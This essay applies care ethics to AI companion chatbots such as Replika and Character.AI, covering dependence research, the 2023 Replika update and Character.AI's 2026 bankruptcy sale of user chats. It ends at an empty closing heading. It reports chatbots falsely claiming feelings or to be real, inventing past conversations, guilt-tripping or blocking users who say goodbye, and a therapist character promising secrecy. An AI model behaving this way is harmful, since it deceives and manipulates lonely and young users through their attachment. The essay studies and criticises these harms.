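# Care ethics and AI companion chatbots: the relational harms of Replika and Character.AI

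## What does care ethics ask about companion chatbots?

A companion chatbot is an AI product designed for a continuing emotional or social relationship with its user. People use these chatbots for friendship, romance, comfort or role-play, and two of the best known are Replika and Character.AI. Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from relationships, dependence and the work of meeting particular people's needs. Psychologists and philosophers developed it from the early 1980s, mostly with parents, teachers, nurses and disabled people in mind. It is not obvious whether care ethics fits a relationship in which one party is a program run by a company.

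### What the two products offer

The software company Luka launched Replika in 2017. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) recounts that the app reportedly began as a "digital monument" to a dead friend of Luka's co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda. A Replika user sets up a single companion, chooses its name, looks and personality, and keeps talking to it. Character.AI offers a large catalogue of ready-made characters, some of them far from comforting. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) mentions a "Toxic Girlfriend" and an "Alice the Bully". Not every user is in love with a chatbot, and much of what people do with these characters is storytelling. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 155 transcripts donated by adult users of the two products and set aside 41 because they contained only role-played fiction.

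Some users do become attached, though, and several design features make this easier. The most detailed description of these features comes from Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), who work in philosophy, human-computer interaction and law. In September 2023, each of them opened a free Replika account and kept a journal for about two weeks. Three academics looking for problems don't represent users in general, and the version they tried is now three years old, but their journals are still good evidence of what Luka had built at the time.

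A Replika user first chooses a persona, which includes a face, a character and a type of relationship. In the 2023 version, "friend" was free, while "girlfriend", "wife", "sister" and "mentor" required a subscription. When one researcher asked a Replika set to "friend" for an ordinary selfie, it sent a blurred romantic one with a prompt to upgrade.

The chatbots also claimed to have feelings. In their messages, they declared love, complained of not being good enough, and repeatedly said they had missed the user. When one researcher objected that a companion was a bot, it replied that it was real, only "a bit different from other people".

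Memory gives all this some continuity. Older companions ran on scripts and soon repeated themselves, whereas current ones, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, can draw on earlier conversations. In the journals, though, the memory was poor, and one Replika's diary described conversations that had never taken place. Companions are also always available. Luka's website promises one that is "always here to listen and talk", and Character.AI sets few or no limits on the length of a session, according to Carlton in *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?*, an explainer from the Center for Humane Technology. Carlton also accuses the company of designing for long sessions in order to collect data, but the Center is an advocacy group and the accusation is not a research finding.

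Knowing how the software works offers little protection against becoming attached to it. All three researchers understood that a language model has no intentions, but one began to feel sorry for the Replika, which seemed confused and apologetic, and bought it a pair of jeans. When called to dinner, the same researcher promised to come in a minute but logged off half an hour later.

Two events made these products a test case for care ethics. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and some users reported grief. From October 2024 Character.AI faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers. In one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, alleges that he had become deeply attached to one of the company's characters and withdrawn from life offline.

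### Care and justice

Care ethics began as a criticism of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. Kohlberg had studied only males to derive its six stages, which lead from self-interest through social convention to impartial principles of justice. Women tended to score at stage three, where being good means helping and pleasing others. His colleague Carol Gilligan observed in *In a Different Voice* (1985) that the traits people praised in women, such as sensitivity to the needs of others, were the same ones that marked them as morally immature.

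Gilligan's most famous illustration comes from interviews with two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, in a chapter of her 1982 book that a law review reprinted as *Images of Relationship* (2005). The interviewer asks both children whether Heinz should steal a drug that would save his dying wife, since he cannot afford it and the druggist will not lower the price. Jake says yes, because life is worth more than property, and he thinks a judge would agree. He calls the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy thinks Heinz should not steal the drug, but also that his wife should not die. She points out that he might go to jail and be unable to look after his wife if she fell ill again. She thinks he and the druggist should talk until they find another way.

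Amy scores a full stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thinks the interviewer failed to understand her. Amy assumes Heinz must act and is working out how. She thinks the druggist is wrong not to respond to a woman who needs him, while Jake sees a conflict between property and life.

Two children cannot show how boys and girls differ, and Gilligan says she chose Amy to bring out a problem of interpretation. Critics have disputed her wider results too. Her later work no longer ties care to women as such. In a volume of lectures on care, the Fundació Grífols quotes her view that "within a democratic framework, care is a human ethic". These doubts do not undermine the contrast between two ways of seeing a moral problem, which Carse (1991) summarises. Someone with a justice orientation takes an impartial standpoint and derives judgements from universal principles and rights. Someone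 with a care orientation does not think impartiality is essential to morality, and relies on a trained perception of the situation and of what the people in it need.

The druggist owns the drug and may set his price, but Amy still thinks he has done wrong. A company that owns a companion chatbot can be in the same position. A critic who thinks like Jake will look for a broken contract or a violated right. If there is none, a critic who thinks like Amy can still ask whether somebody needed a response from the company and did not get one.

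### The carer and the cared-for

Gilligan described a way of thinking, whereas the philosopher Nel Noddings tried to define caring itself. In *Caring* (1984), Noddings says that caring requires both a carer, whom she calls the "one-caring", and a "cared-for". The carer is engrossed in the other person, meaning that she attends to his situation as he experiences it and does not project her own onto him. Her energy then shifts from her own projects to his needs, which Noddings calls motivational displacement.

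In a later essay, *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, Noddings explains that caring is complete only when the cared-for acknowledges the effort in some way, though gratitude is not required. For example, an infant wriggles and smiles, a patient sighs with relief, or a student gets on happily with the work. Without such a response, the carer may deserve credit for trying, but there is no caring relation. In mature relationships, the two people also regularly switch between caring and being cared for.

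The description mostly fails when the carer is a companion chatbot. The software produces sentences that an attentive person might produce, but it has no projects of its own to put aside. If the user is the carer, as with the jeans, there is nobody to receive the gift. Noddings allows that people care about lawns, kitchens and ideas, but she treats this as different because there is no other subject whose reality one could try to grasp.

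Monti and colleagues base their case against Replika on its lack of reciprocity. Reciprocity requires each side to be able to recognise and respond to the other's needs, which they consider structurally impossible with a chatbot because it has no needs or experience. They argue that Luka, Replika's developer, injures users' dignity by inviting them to be vulnerable in a conversation with no one at the other end, and they call this a subtle form of dehumanisation.

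The first half of this argument is persuasive, at least if the chatbot has no experience. The second half needs more support than Monti and colleagues give it. A diary cannot reciprocate either, and nobody loses dignity by confiding in one. Replika differs from a diary because Luka advertises a "companion who cares" and then charges for closer versions of it. The better complaint is therefore about the promise and the terms of sale, both of which a company could change. Monti and colleagues accept that some lonely or marginalised users may find solace in a chatbot, or a safe place to practise conversation.

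### Dependency and the work of care

*The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay, 2011) gives care ethicists reasons not to disapprove of people for depending on a chatbot. Eva Feder Kittay is a philosopher and the mother of a woman with severe intellectual disability who relies on others for everything. She thinks the ideal of the independent adult is a fiction, because we all begin life dependent and become so again in illness and old age. A decent society, in her view, is organized around that fact. She borrows from Gilligan two high-school girls' definitions of dependence, one as the opposite of independence and the other as the opposite of isolation.

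A man who talks to his Replika every evening may be losing the ability to manage without it, or he may be less alone than he was, or both. Emotional dependence, meaning reliance on the chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to give up, therefore does not by itself show that something is wrong. On Kittay's account, we have to look at the party the person depends on and how well that party responds. Inequality is not a problem in itself either, since her central example is a relationship between people of vastly unequal powers, which can still be good.

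Kittay sets a standard for care, which she describes as a kind of labour, an attitude and a virtue. The labour goes badly without the attitude, because only someone open to another person will understand what that person needs. The help must also be something the person can take up, and Kittay says that help that is not appropriate is not care.

If Noddings is right, a companion chatbot's software can hardly meet this standard. The company is the obvious alternative, but it does not fit neatly into Noddings's pair either. She distinguishes caring *for* someone, which happens in direct encounters, from caring *about* distant people one will never meet. A company with millions of users seems able only to care about them.

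The political theorist Joan Tronto offers a scheme that accommodates organisations better. In *Care*, a chapter of *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she treats care as a continuing process with four connected phases and attaches a virtue to each. Different people can carry out different phases. The right-hand column below applies her scheme to a chatbot company.

| Phase | Virtue | Question for the company |
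|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Does anyone notice which users lean on the product, and for what? |
| Taking care of | Responsibility | Has anyone accepted the job of responding? |
| Care-giving | Competence | Can the product, or a person behind it, meet the needs that it invites users to voice? |
| Care-receiving | Responsiveness | Can users report how the help went, and does the company then change anything? |

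A chatbot's soothing reply at two in the morning belongs in the third row, and even if the reply is good, the company may still fail in the other three. Together, the four rows describe a responsibility to care, meaning an obligation to notice and meet the needs of someone who depends on you. This is wider than the duty of care in negligence law, which is an obligation to take reasonable care not to injure people whom one's conduct may foreseeably harm. It may be too wide, since a bartender also has lonely regulars and few people would hold him to all four rows. A care ethicist can answer that the bartender does not advertise himself as a companion who cares.

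### Relational harm and harm minimisation

Most discussion of chatbot safety starts from harm. Harm minimisation means identifying bad outcomes, such as self-harm or exposure to sexual content, and taking measures to make them rarer or less severe. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a careful version of this approach. It defines a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The paper traces hypothetical paths from a companion's traits, such as the lack of a natural point at which the relationship might end, to effects such as reduced autonomy. It acknowledges that most of these paths have not yet been tested.

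Relational harm is harm that lies in how a relationship is formed, conducted or ended, or in its effect on the user's other relationships. The idea comes from Kittay, who writes that care ethicists understand moral harm less as a violation of rights than as a failure of responsibility and responsiveness, and that the harm they most want to avoid is the severing of valued connections. Nguyen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, counting only adverse outcomes that a reader can link to the relationship with the AI, such as distress, lost confidence or, in one transcript, a divorce. This definition is sensible for coding transcripts, but it leaves out cases in which one party conducts the relationship badly and this has not yet led to such an outcome.

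In an invented case, Ruth is 58, divorced and lonely. She talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every night, and at the end of each session it tells her that it will miss her. She sleeps well, keeps her job, can afford the subscription and sees her few friends as often as before. She would score the same on any wellbeing questionnaire as she did last year.

Even after finding no injury, a care ethicist would ask what Ruth needs and whether anybody has asked her. If she mentions that she would like to ring her sister, does the chatbot help her do it or steer her back to the app? Who decided that the chatbot should say it misses her, and was that for her sake? Someone who aims only to minimise harm would find no injury and move on to users in worse trouble. There are good reasons to do that, since a company's safety staff have limited time and some users are in danger.

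The answers may show that Ruth is a sensible woman with a harmless habit. A care ethicist who assumed otherwise would be projecting a need onto her, which Noddings warns carers against. But if the answers are bad, there are grounds to object even though every measurement is fine.

The two approaches overlap. Knox and colleagues list deception and the diminished quality of human relationships as harms, so they too could object to "I will miss you" if it misleads Ruth. They differ from care ethics on unmet needs. Their framework does not count a failure to benefit someone as harm, whereas Amy saw the druggist's failure to help as the whole problem.

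### Relations with the AI itself

Relational analysis is a wider field than care ethics, and some writers in it ask what people owe to the AI. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue that nobody can verify whether an artificial system is conscious, so we should consider how to treat such systems without waiting for proof of an inner life. They draw on the philosophers David Gunkel, who wants to replace the search for properties such as consciousness with a relational account, and Mark Coeckelbergh, who holds that moral status grows out of social practices. They propose graduated moral consideration for AI systems, without claiming that any current system is conscious.

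Noddings and Kittay give this view little direct support, because both reason from human need and human response, and the user is the one with needs. But users raise the question themselves. Knox and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post from about 2022 by a user who had realised that a Replika's existence depended on their conversations and wanted to know how it would go on without them. The user knew it was a program and had stopped talking to it for a day out of worry. A care ethicist can ask what Luka should do for this user without settling whether the Replika has moral standing.

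## When does attachment become harmful dependence or manipulation?

If Kittay is right that dependence is no fault in itself, what matters is whether the company behind the chatbot responds to it with care or exploits it. Dependence can also do harm that nobody planned. For example, a lonely man might neglect his friends for a chatbot that never pressed him to stay. Manipulation of attachment means using a person's bond with the chatbot to steer their behaviour in ways that bypass their judgement, for example to keep them online. Such manipulation can also fail, as when a chatbot sends messages pleading with a user to stay and the user closes the app anyway.

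Some philosophers think the relationship wrongs users even when they are neither dependent nor manipulated, because the chatbot can give nothing back.

### A relationship that runs one way

Monti and colleagues base their charge of dehumanisation on the view of Kittay and other care ethicists that people have dignity partly through relationships with others who are also vulnerable and can recognise vulnerability. Since a chatbot cannot recognise vulnerability, they conclude that a simulated caring relationship treats the user as less than human, although nobody describes the user that way.

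They also expect wider effects. People who get used to a chatbot's limited care may stop expecting anything better from friends or lovers, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls an adaptive preference. Institutions may also buy software instead of paying for human company.

The three researchers' own two-week journals cannot confirm these predictions, because two weeks is too short to show anyone's idea of friendship changing. They also tested Replika by posing as, for example, a fan of mass surveillance, which is not how most people treat a companion. Their claim about the effect on other relationships relies on a 2020 study by Shin and Kim, who found that people who humanise machines more also tend to dehumanise other people. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people with a low opinion of others prefer machines.

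If the fault lies in Luka's promises and terms of sale rather than in the software itself, the charge may hold for only some companion apps. Monti and colleagues partly accept this, since they speak well of Wysa, a mental-health chatbot that gives users access to human therapists.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, agree that a chatbot does not care about its user, but they argue that the user cannot be a friend to the chatbot either. A friend wants the other to do well for the other's own sake, which makes sense only if the other has a good of its own. A camel has such a good, so cyanide is bad for it whatever anyone wants from it. Lott and Hasselberger argue that a chatbot has no such good and is like a car, where sand in the fuel line is bad only because people want to drive it.

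Lott and Hasselberger argue that what counts as doing well for a Replika character depends entirely on what its makers wanted. This is their answer to the objection that users love the character and not the code. They imagine a "Lamentbot", designed to be miserable so that therapists can practise on it, which would be broken if it cheered up.

Lott and Hasselberger's argument is convincing for current systems, the only ones they discuss, but it does not show that anyone is worse off. On their view, a woman who considers herself her Replika's friend is mistaken, but she may get something else out of it, as people do from novels. They also worry that a companion with no needs will teach its user to be self-centred and so make loneliness worse, but they offer no data for this prediction about behaviour.

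Their argument does explain one way attachment can hurt users, which is that they may care for something that cannot benefit from it. Monti and colleagues report that some users in Laestadius and colleagues' 2022 analysis of 582 Reddit posts about Replika put what they took to be the chatbot's needs before their own. Those users chose to post, so they may not be typical, and the software they used is now long out of date. But Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in a more recent transcript, in which a woman told her companion that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. In Noddings's terms, she was a carer with no cared-for. Yet she also credited the companion with helping to keep her alive, so it would be rash to say that she should never have had it.

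### How much dependence is harmful?

Some researchers now measure dependence separately from harm or loneliness. A randomised trial from MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. It measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately to see how each was connected with loneliness. However, OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion, and the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied bear more directly on Replika and Character.AI.

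Nguyen and colleagues searched 114 transcripts for 14 behaviours that might signal overreliance, and separately for 35 kinds of relational harm. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the transcripts and relational harm in 12 (10.5%). The higher figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviours, talking about one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, are what people use these products for. More troubling signs were rare. Five transcripts contained a claim that the AI was uniquely able to meet the user's needs, and only one contained a sign that the user was returning compulsively.

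The lower figure has a different problem because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", so dependence and harm overlap partly by definition. Several of the cases also do not look like exploitation. One man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied incompetently by asking for his name. Another user's chatbot reasonably encouraged her to see a therapist, but she said she could not afford one.

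The evidence about teenagers is more worrying but harder to generalise from. *Romance, Relief, and Regret* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum by users who said they were 13 to 17. Some described skipping classes, losing sleep and neglecting friends, and one reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated that they could not stop, and in 15 they described quitting and coming back.

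These figures do not show how many teenage users have a problem. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", so they were bound to find people who were worried about their use. They also relied on a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge which writers were teenagers.

The posts are better evidence of how dependence begins and ends. Many of these teenagers had turned to a chatbot because something was missing from their lives. One created a father figure, and another started after a girlfriend left. In 18 posts, teenagers said they used the app less once they had more company or other priorities, and in 17 they said they gave it up because the company's content filters had made the conversations dull. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that heavy use may reflect an unmet need, and that abrupt restrictions leave that need unmet. Care ethicists have good reason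 to agree, since a screen-time limit restricts how long a teenager uses the app without responding to what the teenager needs.

### Do companions make people lonelier?

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research led by De Freitas, which found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness because users feel heard. In one part of the earlier research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

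Dependence and relief from loneliness can also occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises work by Liu and colleagues, who identified a group of "satisfied dependents" among chatbot users. These people reported less loneliness but scored higher on problematic use. This kind of survey cannot show whether the chatbot caused either.

A randomised experiment can provide stronger evidence because the researchers decide who gets the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The researchers found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against calling companions inherently addictive. However, using an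 assigned chatbot for three weeks is very different from choosing a romance with one and continuing it for years.

The evidence for longer periods is only observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. These associations were small. Each standard deviation increase in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. The indirect link between intensity of use and lower wellbeing, through less time with people, was about 0.02.

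Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement, the idea that time with the chatbot replaces time with people. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use and wellbeing, so people may have turned to the chatbot after losing touch with friends. Early use did not directly predict later wellbeing once the researchers controlled for later use. Almost 63% of the original group dropped out, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them, and heavier users were less likely to return.

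Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how many had originally come for companionship. This helps explain how attachment develops, since someone may drift into a relationship with a chatbot without having looked for one. If the danger is displacement, Ruth is probably at little risk, because her nightly chats have not reduced her time with friends. None of this is evidence of manipulation, because the researchers did not study what the chatbots said to keep people talking.

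### What happens when users say goodbye

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) gives a commercial reason to expect manipulation. Lonely people want to be less lonely, but a company earns more from users who stay online and remain attached. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. They accept that the two interests partly overlap, since users will value a service that helps them. They also blame declining public investment in mental health services and community life, which creates a market for these companies. Their article is theoretical, so it explains why companies might manipulate users but does not measure whether they do.

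De Freitas and colleagues measured how often companion apps respond manipulatively when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. They then had GPT-4o play the user on six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said it was leaving, and the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They collected 200 replies from each app.

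| App | Manipulative replies | Sources of income at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Adverts and paid extras |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Adverts and paid extras |
| Replika | 31.0% | Paid extras |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | Paid extras |
| Chai | 13.5% | Adverts and paid extras |
| Flourish | 0% | Neither |

Flourish's clean record fits Muldoon and Parke's account, since the wellness app is run by a public benefit corporation. Chai fits it less well. It carried adverts and still had less than half Replika's rate, so companies under commercial pressure evidently still have some choice.

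It is less clear that anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues saw only what the chatbots wrote, not the companies' instructions or training methods. Language models learn from human conversation, in which people often protest when a friend leaves. On Character.AI, users write many of the characters. The definition of manipulation is also broad. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a well-meaning host might also say. Some replies are much harder to excuse, such as those in which the character grabs the user's arm or forbids them to leave.

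The audit therefore shows that companies sold products that behaved this way, but not that they planned it. Flourish's result suggests that they could have prevented it. Intent matters less in care ethics than in a fraud trial, because a company that never checks how its chatbot responds to a tired user has already failed at what Tronto calls attentiveness.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Some received a plain farewell, and others received one of five manipulative replies. After the plain farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages.

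Curiosity explained much of that effect and enjoyment none of it. When the researchers examined some people's later messages, they found that three-quarters of these people had repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Similarly, in Monti and colleagues' study, seeing Replika "typing" was enough to keep one of the researchers online, even though they weren't enjoying the conversation.

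This is good evidence of manipulation, but not of manipulation that exploits attachment. The participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes and had not formed a bond with it. The neediest reply, in which the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user, added the least time to the conversation, and guilt did not contribute to the results. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this because the participants had known the chatbot so briefly. A person who has talked to the same companion every night for two years might well react differently.

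Eighty extra seconds do little harm, and someone who aims only to minimise harm could reasonably ignore them. A care ethicist would object that the user has just stated a need, even if it is only to go to bed, and the chatbot works against it. The companies also have a selfish reason to take this objection seriously. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app.

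### "The AI companion who cares"

Luka's homepage describes Replika as a companion who cares and is "Always on your side". Nomi, a rival app, offers a companion "with Memory and a Soul". Muldoon and Parke think such slogans encourage people to see the products as more than tools. Luka is more cautious elsewhere. Monti and colleagues note that its 2023 terms of service called Replika a "self-help program". New users also saw a notice that Replika could not help anyone in a crisis, with a button marked "I'm not in crisis".

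Lott and Hasselberger find the same tension in a testimonial on Luka's website. The customer says he loves his Replika "like she was human", then calls it the best conversational chatbot "money can buy". They think no company can sell a friend without this contradiction, because a real friend is not there to satisfy a customer.

Luka could reply that its customers understand what they are buying. In another testimonial on the site, a user with "regular friends and family" says that a Replika fills "some too quiet corners" of a solitary life in the city. Luka chose the quotation, but nothing in it suggests confusion. Adults also hear banks and insurers claim to care about them, and most discount the claim.

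But feelings do not always follow beliefs. Muldoon and Parke borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. One of the teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study was heartbroken when a character stopped being affectionate, despite knowing that it was not real. Films can also move people who know the characters are not real, and we do not usually accuse directors of manipulating the audience's attachment. A companion app differs from a film when it asks a user who is upset to pay more for a closer relationship with a character.

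Luka came close to doing that with the blurred romantic selfie and its prompt to upgrade. This is a single incident from one researcher's journal, and the choice of picture may have been a mistake. But the paywall was a decision by someone at Luka, not an accident of the language model, so the incident is better evidence of design than any of the clingy goodbyes.

The slogan would be easier to defend if it described the company rather than the chatbot. Luka's staff could care for users in a recognisable way by finding out which ones were struggling, stopping the chatbot from pleading with people who want to leave, and keeping sales prompts out of intimate conversations.

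## What is owed to users when a companion is changed or shut down?

A company that has looked after its users for years can still fail them when it shuts a companion down. The severed connections that Kittay warns about are always possible with a companion chatbot, because it lasts only as long as a company runs it. The company can also change the chatbot's personality overnight while keeping its name and face, as Luka did with Replika in February 2023.

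### The Replika update

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile people. The chatbot could produce sexual replies, yet Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not check their ages. The Garante also thought Luka had no legal basis for processing children's data, because a child cannot agree to a binding contract.

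At about the same time, Luka stopped Replikas in Italy and elsewhere from engaging in erotic role-play, a feature it had advertised and sold to subscribers. Companions that had role-played passionately a week earlier now changed the subject. Users on Reddit wrote about grief and betrayal, and the forum's moderators posted suicide-prevention resources. In late March Luka partly relented and let people who had joined before 1 February return to the 30 January version. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that at the time of the order Luka had no age checks, had an inadequate privacy policy and had not properly identified a legal basis for its use of data.

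The best-known outpouring of grief from Replika users came after Italy's order, although Pasandi and Pasandi write that Italy banned the app after users reported grief. The sequence matters because the Garante's complaint was about data and children. The Garante did not tell Luka to change the companions of adults in other countries.

In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and other researchers compared Reddit posts from before and after the update and found that it led users to see their companion as no longer the same individual. The more users felt this, the more they mourned and the less they valued the new version. In a survey, users of companion apps also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

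This study supports the conclusion that some users react to a change in a companion's personality much as they would to losing someone. Pasandi and Pasandi go further and call it causal evidence that the update damaged users' mental health. The comparison of Reddit posts is too weak to show that, because upset people have more reason to post than contented ones and a post is not a diagnosis.

Errors in the app had upset Replika's users long before this. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* examined 14,081 Reddit posts and comments about such errors, all from before 2021, and found intimate language in half of them. That figure comes from a keyword search that does not distinguish "I love you" from "I love this app", and the average tone was mildly positive for every type of error. Still, the paper's main proposal, that developers assess the relationships people have with a chatbot before changing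 it, is sensible.

Luka's decision to end erotic role-play is defensible, since no company has to supply sexual content forever, but the way Luka carried it out is much harder to defend. It had taken money for a romantic partner and then altered that partner without warning. The restoration in March suggests that Luka could have kept the old version running for existing adult users while it decided what to do. In *Corporate Responsibility for the Termination of Digital Friends* (2023), the philosophers Nick Munn and Dan Weijers argue that companies that create digital friends are responsible for how they end them. This responsibility doesn't prevent a company from closing a service.

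### Teenagers on Character.AI

Character.AI gave more warning when it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company announced the change in late October 2025 and said it would take effect by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). Until then it limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit week by week. It also said it was building other ways for them to use the characters, such as making videos and stories.

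Many teenagers were upset anyway. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes one who "cried over it for days". Newser also mentions "months of warning", but by Fortune's dates users had less than four weeks. The company could have foreseen the reaction by asking a few young people. Bryant (2025), in *More than a Chatbot*, recalls that student advisers to ConnectSafely, an online safety organisation, predicted grief, confusion and anger.

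Grief does not prove that the company handled the ending badly, because people grieve after good endings too. Lowering the time limit gradually was reasonable, since it gave teenagers a chance to get used to the loss. But it did not meet the needs that had brought some of them to the app, and making videos was unlikely to do so either.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued rules for AI companions in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction". Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) lists the main duties. Companies must not encourage addictive use, and they must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous chat, respond to signs of dependence with a pop-up message, and intervene when someone is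 in extreme distress. Users have the right to copy or delete their chat histories.

Most of these duties make sense only if companions stay in operation, yet several large companies withdrew theirs. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) compares two of these withdrawals. Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature immediately on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, before deleting them on 15 October. The companies may have had good reason to be cautious, because the rules also ban services that "induce emotional dependence", and it is hard to predict which companions will. But ByteDance evidently thought it could keep offering AI characters on Maoxiang.

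The users' accounts resemble those from Replika. Li Linlin, 24, exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Other people uploaded their chat histories to rival apps, hoping to revive their partners. Reporters look for striking stories, so we can't infer from these cases how common such grief was. They do show a problem with the policy, since the people it was meant to protect, those most dependent on a companion, were also likely to be hurt most by an abrupt closure.

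### Selling a companion in bankruptcy

Character.AI's adult users have also faced losing the whole service. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable and investors' worries about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026).

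In a post that day, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users frankly that it would wind the platform down if it could not find a suitable buyer. It explained how to export chats or delete an account and linked to a page of support resources. A link is not much to offer someone who may be about to lose a companion, but by including it the company acknowledged that the news could be distressing. It also said it intended to tell subscribers in advance about changes to paid features. It made no such commitment to free users, who can be just as attached.

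Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won its app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. The bankruptcy court must approve both sales and is due to hear them on 7 and 8 December 2026.

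The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's platform because it included users' chats. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company held conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million minors' accounts. The records also included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Under the opening bid, the buyer would not have to keep the existing privacy protections. The states asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale.

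Some users had reason to expect privacy. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, cites a court filing by the states about a character that posed as a therapist. When consumer groups tested it, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Someone who confides in a "therapist" is not obviously treating the conversation as fiction, even if the company might say that a character's lines are. The company also chose to keep what users confided.

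The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was also an unknown company, formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as opening bidder. Character.AI asked to keep the name of the bidder's backer confidential, but the judge insisted on disclosure. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

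Responding to critics in its 2 December announcement, Character.AI said it was selling a working platform, not handing data to a data buyer, and that chats would move with the platform so people could keep their characters and histories. It also said that no accounts or data of under-18s would go to Smirks and Pangs. That promise would meet the states' most serious objection if the court enforces it, but the transfer would still include the data of teenagers the company mistakes for adults. Jones adds that AI models can retain personal information from the conversations used to train them, so excluding minors' accounts may not remove all their information.

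The company's reply shows how privacy and continuity can conflict for adults. Suppose Ruth, the woman who talks to a companion every night, uses Character.AI. The chats she would least like a stranger to own are probably the ones that make the companion hers. If the court excluded them from the sale, it would protect her privacy but take away much of what she values. Jones also wants the court to consider ordering the destruction of models trained on children's chats. If it did so, Ruth might lose the companion altogether.

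The company could resolve this by telling Ruth who the buyer is and what it may do with her chats, then letting her choose whether to transfer, export or delete them. Asking 21 million account holders would take time, and some would never answer. The company could withhold those people's chats from the buyer for a few months in case they came back. The bankruptcy process gave users much less say. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which the company posted on 5 November, gave anyone who objected to the sale until 18 November to file in writing with a court clerk in Delaware. Lawyers can follow that procedure, but it falls far short of the responsiveness Tronto expects of caregivers.

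### What a good ending would involve

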